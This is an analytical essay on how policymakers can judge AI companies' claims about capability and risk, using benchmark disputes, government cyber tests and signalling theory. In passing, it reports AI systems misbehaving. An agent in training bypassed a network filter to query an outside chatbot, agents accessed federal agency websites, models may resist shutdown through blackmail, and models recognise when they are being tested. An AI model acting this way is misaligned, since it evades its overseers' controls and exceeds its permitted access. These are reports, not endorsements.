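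Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company and the administration agreed on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) responded in more detail in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

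The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks put it, because a startup with revenue of $20 million has no duties under the law. It is a less complete answer to the worry about competition, because a rival with revenue of $600 million would have to publish the same safety protocols as Anthropic, which then had annualized revenue of $7 billion and could far more easily afford the staff this takes.

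Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. He said an AI regulator would resemble the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that the delays would give China an advantage. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". By Sacks's account, the two men agree that the technology is powerful but disagree about who should hold it. A legislator could likewise accept what Anthropic reports about its models and still oppose the bills it supports. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article from September 2026, also accepts that AI is having a significant effect across America but questions Amodei's motives.

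After members of Congress gave Sam Altman a friendly hearing, Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, attributed their warmth to private events such as a dinner he had held for them. She told a reporter that executives such as Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, encourage the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. AI Now quotes her calling this "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry that benefits. The British parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed did need help with the subject because they lacked staff and time, but government scientists or university researchers could provide much of that help as well as a company could.

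### Sincere error

Some critics believe that the people making these claims are sincere. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 19 March 2025) argues that the people who develop AGI have passed through a filter "that sorts believers from unbelievers", since few students would train for a career they thought impossible or undesirable. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, October 2025) compares a conference on the threats of AGI to a church service for someone else's faith.

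If Salvaggio is right about the filter, agreement within a company is weak evidence that AGI is near. Suppose one engineer in ten expects AGI soon and only those engineers apply to AI companies. Every engineer they hire will then expect AGI soon, whether or not it is near.

Company staff also have information that critics lack. They work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted in September 2026, and have early data on later models months in advance. Working so closely with the models gives staff both better information and a stronger bias, and outsiders cannot tell from a warning's tone which of the two produced it. But they can check insiders' claims about a model once somebody else has tested it.

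### The opposite complaint

Salvaggio mainly faults policymakers for believing the companies far too readily. He thinks a politician facing many connected problems will naturally crave the single answer that AI companies are selling. His evidence includes an interview in which Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein went through half a dozen definitions of AGI, starting with a system that does anything a person can do at a computer and ending with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that the last definition would include a calculator.

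He also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports his article's title less than it seems to, because the question was about whether current approaches would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A respondent who expected somebody to find a better method within three years could have given the same answer.

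Scherer complains that even the industry's opponents have accepted its story. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The number came mainly from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to assess federal job descriptions.

Time and Salvaggio described the same capital five months apart, and both can be right. A minister may welcome a promise of growth and dismiss a warning of catastrophe that rests on the same forecast, because the promise justifies things he already wants to do. Lawmakers also doubt some companies more than others. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that its model matched American ones at a much lower cost. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether the model was as powerful as the company said,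 and Senator John Cornyn passing on a suggestion that China might be lying. Both men reacted before anyone could have shown them much evidence, and in the same interviews they were already discussing what the United States should do if the claim were true.

### When companies warned that a model was dangerous

GPT-2 is the oldest case, and OpenAI published most of the evidence itself. It released the model in four sizes over nine months and asked outside researchers to study each. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) explains that misuse of a smaller version, or the researchers' findings, could have changed the release plan. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. It also reports that researchers at Cornell asked people to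 rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the size below that 6.07, so the full model was barely more convincing than the version already public.

OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" in those nine months. Its warning was right about the model's capabilities, though wrong over that period about how people would use them. But OpenAI had presented the warning as a precaution, and its readiness to publish unexciting results makes it less likely that the warning was a stunt.

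The evidence on Mythos Preview is much better, because a government tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) claimed "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, and the company's announcement claimed a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

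The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in a later round Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and that it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it had failed at first, in three of ten.

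These networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The most frightening claim in the press, that the model could cripple power grids and hospitals, went well beyond what these tests showed. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the capabilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

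Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the two hacking skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A few of the results came from the companies' own tests, but several of the largest jumps did not.

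The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their average for 2025. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for selected organisations to search their code with Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that higher spending might explain part of the improvement.

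Anthropic's lead was also short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model performed about as well as Mythos on the British institute's tests. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. It adds that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

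### When companies reported a score

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a slogan that Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model must work out without instructions. The best models scored under 1 per cent when the benchmark appeared earlier that year, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that it leaves almost no room for improvement.

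ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model on the same games, 99.9 and 62.7 per cent. The runs differed in the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and keeps track of its work. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

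The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the OpenAI harness with reasoning set to zero, 34 points more than at full effort in the standard harness. News reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the OpenAI harness with the 7.8 per cent its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard one, a gap of 92 points. With both models in the standard harness, the gap was 55 points.

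OpenAI has a fair argument for preferring the 99.9 per cent score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before the launch, argues that the standard harness understates the ability of OpenAI's models because it discards reasoning they would normally keep. A customer who uses those settings gets something closer to the 99.9 per cent model. The score therefore describes OpenAI's product reasonably well, but it is misleading when used to compare that product with other companies'. Even the lower score is far higher than the less than 1 per cent recorded about six months earlier.

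OpenAI also changed figures on its launch page after publishing it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared copies of the page and found that a mathematics score for Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent within three hours and had risen to 83 per cent the next day. While the lowest score was posted, Astra's lead looked much larger than it was. A spokesperson said that the company always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal. That doesn't fully explain these changes, because the page was already public.

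No test of games could show that the AGI era has arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and ARC Prize was careful not to claim that Astra was AGI.

Benchmarks can also be faulty. Companies long competed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, until OpenAI audited it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's report on OpenAI's wish to retire the test, leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct answers, which would lower the scores. Any model that scored above roughly 84 per cent must therefore have passed some of the faulty checks, either by luck or because it had seen the answers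 before. A legislator could not have learned anything useful from one company's two-point lead over another on this test. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Claims about scientific discovery raise a different problem, because it matters how much humans contributed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is over credit, and Anthropic's statement that Claude "helped" may still be accurate. But an aide who took the announcement as evidence that AI can do biology unaided would have been misled about the ability that matters for policy.

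The measurements that companies most like to cite come from outside groups such as METR. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. Anthropic cites a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but the model would still fail about half of such tasks, and METR considers the measure unreliable above 16 hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Models would make up that loss in only about a month at the pace METR had measured in January, with horizons doubling every 89 days.

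| Company claim | Outside evidence | How the claim fared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is too open to misuse to release all at once (2019) | OpenAI and its university partners: propaganda possible, no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Ability confirmed, feared harm absent |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking (April 2026) | AI Security Institute: full takeover of an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI: seven months ahead of trend in exploitation | Held up for exploitation, uncertain for finding flaws, untested against strong defences |
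| Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026) | ARC Prize: 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's features, 62.7 per cent in the standard harness | Large advance confirmed, lead over other models inflated |
| High scores on SWE-bench Verified show coding skill (until 2026) | OpenAI's own audit, and Epoch AI's "Flawed" rating | Small differences in score meaningless |
| Claude helped to discover an enzyme system (September 2026) | Copenhagen group: four years of its own work, shared with Claude | Disputed credit |
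| Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours (2026) | METR: half of attempts succeed, and values above 16 hours are unreliable | Accurate, easily misread |

People checked these claims because they were famous, so the results don't show how often companies exaggerate. Nobody appears to have scored a company's claims systematically.

### Forecasts

Claims about the future have a weaker record, mainly because so few of them can be settled. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, according to Time. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told senators in September 2024 that AGI might be as little as three years away, which would be late 2027. Clark forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and that deadline is now arriving. Whether any of these forecasts comes true will depend partly on the definition, since one model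 could meet some definitions and not others. Salvaggio notes that Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft would accept a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

People outside the companies do not necessarily forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, published its latest AGI timelines in June 2026. The median expert put a demanding version of AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median forecaster put it at 2047. Most of the national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect their version of AGI by 2035. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts who sell no AI models have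 no obvious motive to be too cautious, so this looks like an honest error, opposite to the one Salvaggio suspects the companies of making.

The finding concerns benchmark scores, which can rise faster than usefulness, as the SWE-bench audit shows. An expert who is badly wrong about next year's scores could still be roughly right about 2050.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also had to revise its own estimates toward faster progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

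Small differences in a doubling time become large ones within a year. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows over twelve months by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

A doubling time *d* of eight months gives a growth factor of 2.8 over a year, and one of 4.7 months gives 5.9. The range is as wide for software engineering, where a company could truthfully quote either of two estimates. METR's January doubling time of 89 days implies growth of about 17 times in a year, while a later estimate of 4.2 months, which Help Net Security attributes to METR, implies about seven times.

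### What a policymaker could infer

When outside bodies have tested a company's claim that its model can do a specific thing today, the claim has usually been right about the direction of the advance and often about its size. A senator who dismissed the warning about Mythos Preview as marketing would have been wrong, and could have learned this from the British tests without having to trust Anthropic. Comparisons with rivals deserve much less confidence until somebody has tested every model under the same conditions. So do claims about what will happen after a model is released. GPT-2 gives some reason to doubt them, and the tests of Mythos Preview did not cover the systems people fear for most.

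Forecasts are better treated as a range. A policymaker who discounts company timelines because of the companies' motives should also allow for independent experts' tendency to predict advances later than they happen. They might write a law that would make sense whether powerful AI arrived in 2028 or 2045, for example one whose duties begin when a model passes a particular test rather than on a set date.

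However, independent testers need access to the model. The AI Security Institute could evaluate Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, only because Anthropic gave it access. The most important claims are often about models that no outsider has used, and policymakers can judge those claims only by what the company says and how it behaves.

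## When a warning from an interested company can be believed

A policymaker who cannot test an AI model can still ask what the company would have said if the facts had been different. When Anthropic tells Congress that AI is improving dangerously fast, the statement is informative only to the extent that Anthropic would have been less likely to make it if progress were slow or harmless. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have used models of this problem to explain why an honest warning may persuade nobody and which kinds of conduct persuade better.

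### Why free warnings stay vague

A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender sends a message to a less informed receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both.

In their simplest example, the sender, here the company, knows a number *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *x* stand for how strong a government response AI progress warrants. The policymaker wants her response, *y*, to equal *x*. The company wants it to equal *x* + *b*, where *b* is the company's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, so the policymaker loses (*y* − *x*)² and the company loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)².

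Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the policymaker takes reports at face value. A company that knows *x* is 0.3 will report 0.4, because that gets it the response it wants. Once she learns to subtract 0.1, the company will add 0.2, so she can never rely on an exact figure.

She can rely on a rough warning. If the company can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3, she answers "low" with 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and "high" with 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. A company that knows *x* to be exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both answers, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It does better with "low" if *x* is smaller and with "high" if *x* is larger, so it has no reason to lie.

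The dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, "low" covers fewer cases, until at a bias of 0.25 it covers none. Above 0.25 the company would say "high" whatever it knew, so the policymaker learns nothing and responds with 0.5, her best guess without advice. A smaller bias allows more detail. At 0.05, for example, the company can use three words, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

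With a bias of 0.1, even two words cut the policymaker's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by 63 per cent. But they help only if she listens. If she treats everything an AI company says as hype and ignores it, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and they can become as uninformative as she expected.

An AI company's bias depends on the subject. Investors and customers pay more to a company whose technology they think is powerful, so the company gains if the policymaker overrates what its models can do. It also gains if she underrates how dangerous they are, since she is then less likely to restrict them. A warning that its models are both powerful and dangerous serves the first interest but works against the second. The theory assumes that she knows the size and direction of the bias, but Sacks and Amodei disagree about both when they argue about regulatory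 capture.

### How far a warning should move a policymaker

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress demands action. The company loses nothing by issuing a warning, and would issue one 90 per cent of the time if progress did demand action and 60 per cent of the time if it did not, because warnings bring attention either way. In 1,000 such situations, progress demands action in 200, and the company warns in 180 of them. It also warns in 480 of the other 800. Only 180 of the 660 warnings are right, so hearing one should raise her estimate from 20 to about 27 per cent.

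Now suppose that the company does something expensive, such as cancelling a profitable product. It would do this 50 per cent of the time if progress demanded action and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. It acts in 100 of the 200 serious cases and in 40 of the 800 others. Since 100 of the 140 acts are right, she should move to 71 per cent. All these percentages are illustrative, but the rule behind them is general:

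odds after = odds before × (chance of the act if the claim is true / chance of the act if it is false).

The ratio in brackets is 1.5 for the free warning and 10 for the expensive act. Expense matters only because it affects this ratio. If an act costs a bluffing company no more than it costs a sincere one, and brings both the same reward, both will do it equally often and the policymaker should ignore it. A costly signal is therefore an act that would be too expensive for a company that did not believe its own warning.

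The same rule explains why frequent warnings lose force. A company that warns about everything is more likely to warn when nothing is wrong. If that chance rises from 60 to 85 per cent, a warning raises her estimate only from 20 to 21 per cent. Ten warnings at the original rates would raise it to 94 per cent if each were independent evidence, but a company that has warned once usually has the same reasons to warn again, so the later nine add very little. She would learn more from such a company's silence, which at the original rates should lower her estimate from 20 to 6 per cent.

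A sacrifice shows that the company believes its message, but the message may still be wrong. If AI companies attract believers, as Salvaggio argues, some of them will make sacrifices for forecasts that fail, and the 5 per cent has to include those cases. If the true figure were 20 per cent, her estimate should be 38 per cent rather than 71.

### Advice against interest

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, and that he is most informative when he recommends what he usually opposes. Suppose a policymaker again starts out 20 per cent sure that regulation is needed, and will regulate only if she becomes at least 70 per cent sure. A neutral adviser recommends regulation 80 per cent of the time when it is needed and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. His recommendation raises her confidence only to 50 per cent, so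 his advice never leads her to regulate. An adviser who dislikes regulation recommends it 40 per cent of the time when it is needed and 2 per cent of the time when it isn't. He misses most of the cases where it is needed, but when he does recommend it, her confidence rises to 83 per cent and she regulates.

By this reasoning, a call for slower development would be more believable coming from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, than coming again from Amodei. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Huang disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

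AI companies speak against their own interest when they report their failures. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, The New Indian Express reported. No company would invent such a story to impress customers, so a policymaker can safely believe that it happened. The disclosure is weaker evidence that OpenAI is candid, because the agencies might have traced the visits anyway, and disclosing them early may have done the company less harm.

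### Forgone revenue

That same week OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not meet the company's safety standards. In August the company had already announced a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, according to Axios. In late September, after an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI had said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

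Cancelling a release gives customers a reason to try a rival, so the decision probably cost OpenAI sales, although the company gave no estimate of how many. But many companies would hold back a product that ignored its limits, whatever they thought about the future of AI. OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The cancelled release is strong evidence that this model misbehaved in tests, but much weaker evidence that Congress needs to act on the pace of AI progress, because OpenAI might well have made the same decision if progress were slow.

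A company can also keep using a model it does not sell. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration of Anthropic's research that METR examined in the autumn of 2026 came from unreleased internal models. Stopping training gives up more than cancelling a release, because it delays the next model as well as the current one, so a long pause is a better sign of what a company believes. A two-week pause loses about 4 per cent of a year's training, which a company might accept just to repair its test environment or its reputation. Outsiders would also need access to OpenAI's computing records to confirm what had stopped and for how long.

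### Letting outsiders look

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Testing by a third party that the company does not control can move the company from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure. In the simplest models of disclosure, the listener then assumes that hidden results are bad, because a company with good results would show them. Trade secrets weaken that inference, because they may give a company an honest reason to hide good results.

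The best example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

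Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference probably reflects Anthropic's worry about helping rivals, who would gain less from details of how agents might escape.

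METR's estimate depends on Anthropic's own version of a capability index, so the company supplied both the measure and the data. Still, the outside analysis was more informative than staff's accounts of their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a figure easily mistaken for the speed of the company's progress.

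METR's milder findings about its host, Anthropic, are easier to believe because METR is also willing to criticise the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If an evaluator always agreed with the company, its verdict would not help a policymaker judge whether the company's claim was true.

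METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The November assessment seems to have persuaded people the AI companies had failed to persuade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that many people came to expect faster progress after reading the assessment, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing. He thinks they should have believed the companies sooner. His account fits the theory, since a similar message had more effect when it came from a source with less to gain. But most of these readers follow AI closely, and legislators may react differently.

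### Whether the companies kept their pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. The pledges alone gave little reason to believe either company that day, because neither had yet agreed terms with anyone that would show how much it was prepared to reveal.

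Anthropic went further in keeping its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It could require narrow redactions, but METR could question them in public. This work was separate from the acceleration study, which had begun before the pledge.

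Anthropic gave other evaluators less access or less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and was paying for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie. A favourable report from Accenture will carry less weight than one from METR, because Accenture has more to lose from an unfavourable one.

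OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

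These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it does not amount to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

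Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessment terms it reports come largely from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors. Goodfire's role looks closest to ordinary contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

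OpenAI's treatment of its staff also affects how much assessors can learn. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Assessors who depend on conversations with staff will miss things if the staff are afraid, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

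By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had kept part of its own. Results will take longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's work will run into 2027.

Access does not guarantee a good investigation either. The three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

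### Warnings to investors

A company usually risks more by making a false statement to investors than by exaggerating in an essay. American securities law lets investors sue over false statements and serious omissions in the documents a company uses to first sell its shares. Anthropic wrote in its documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it.

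Anthropic's warning is unusually long. A draft of its IPO filing that Reuters saw in September gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, or 31 per cent. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the public version ran to 335 pages, which puts the share at 28 per cent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave risks 38 of 277 pages, or 14 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

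Legal liability adds little to this warning's credibility. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company left out, but they will find it much harder to sue over a danger that it described and that never came. Lawyers would therefore advise a company to include existential risk even if its executives thought the chance tiny. In the terms of the earlier example, Anthropic would have written the warning perhaps 95 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 90 per cent of the time if it were not, so a policymaker who reads it should hardly change their estimate of the danger.

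Legal liability adds more credibility to statements that a company would prefer to leave out or make look better. The filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic had a strong incentive to make these numbers look better, but could be sued if they were false. It also admitted that models may notice when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission is more informative than the general warning because it is specific and undercuts the reputation for safety that helps Anthropic sell its models. Anthropic did not say in the draft how much it spends on safety.

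The warnings also did not visibly cost Anthropic money. Its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This does not prove that investors thought the warnings were false. They had known about the warnings since the draft leaked in September, and avoiding the shares would not protect an investor from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Investors may care more about smaller failures. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow.

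Executives who knowingly lie in testimony to Congress also face legal risk, but a forecast is not a lie just because it turns out wrong. Liability can therefore deter false reports about a company's tests and accidents far better than it can deter misleading predictions about 2028.

### A researcher who left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before any stock vests, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

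If Jacob Coxon had stayed at Anthropic two more months, he would have been there until early November, shortly before its shares began trading. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier researchers who resigned over safety, typically after their stock had vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company in the same words, which could only have hurt the value of those shares. This is evidence against the suspicion that he was trying to help a rival to Anthropic.

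Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, which counts against the theory that talk of extinction is only a sales technique. It is weaker evidence that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what competition would do later, and four months inside the company gave him only a limited advantage over an outsider in predicting that. His observation that models now routinely recognise tests is more valuable, because he worked with the models and Anthropic made a similar admission in its prospectus.

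Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Axios reported that Hubinger also put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at over 10 per cent. He had not resigned, so he gave up less than Coxon, but a senior safety researcher who says that his employer lacks a plan is unlikely to be promoting it.

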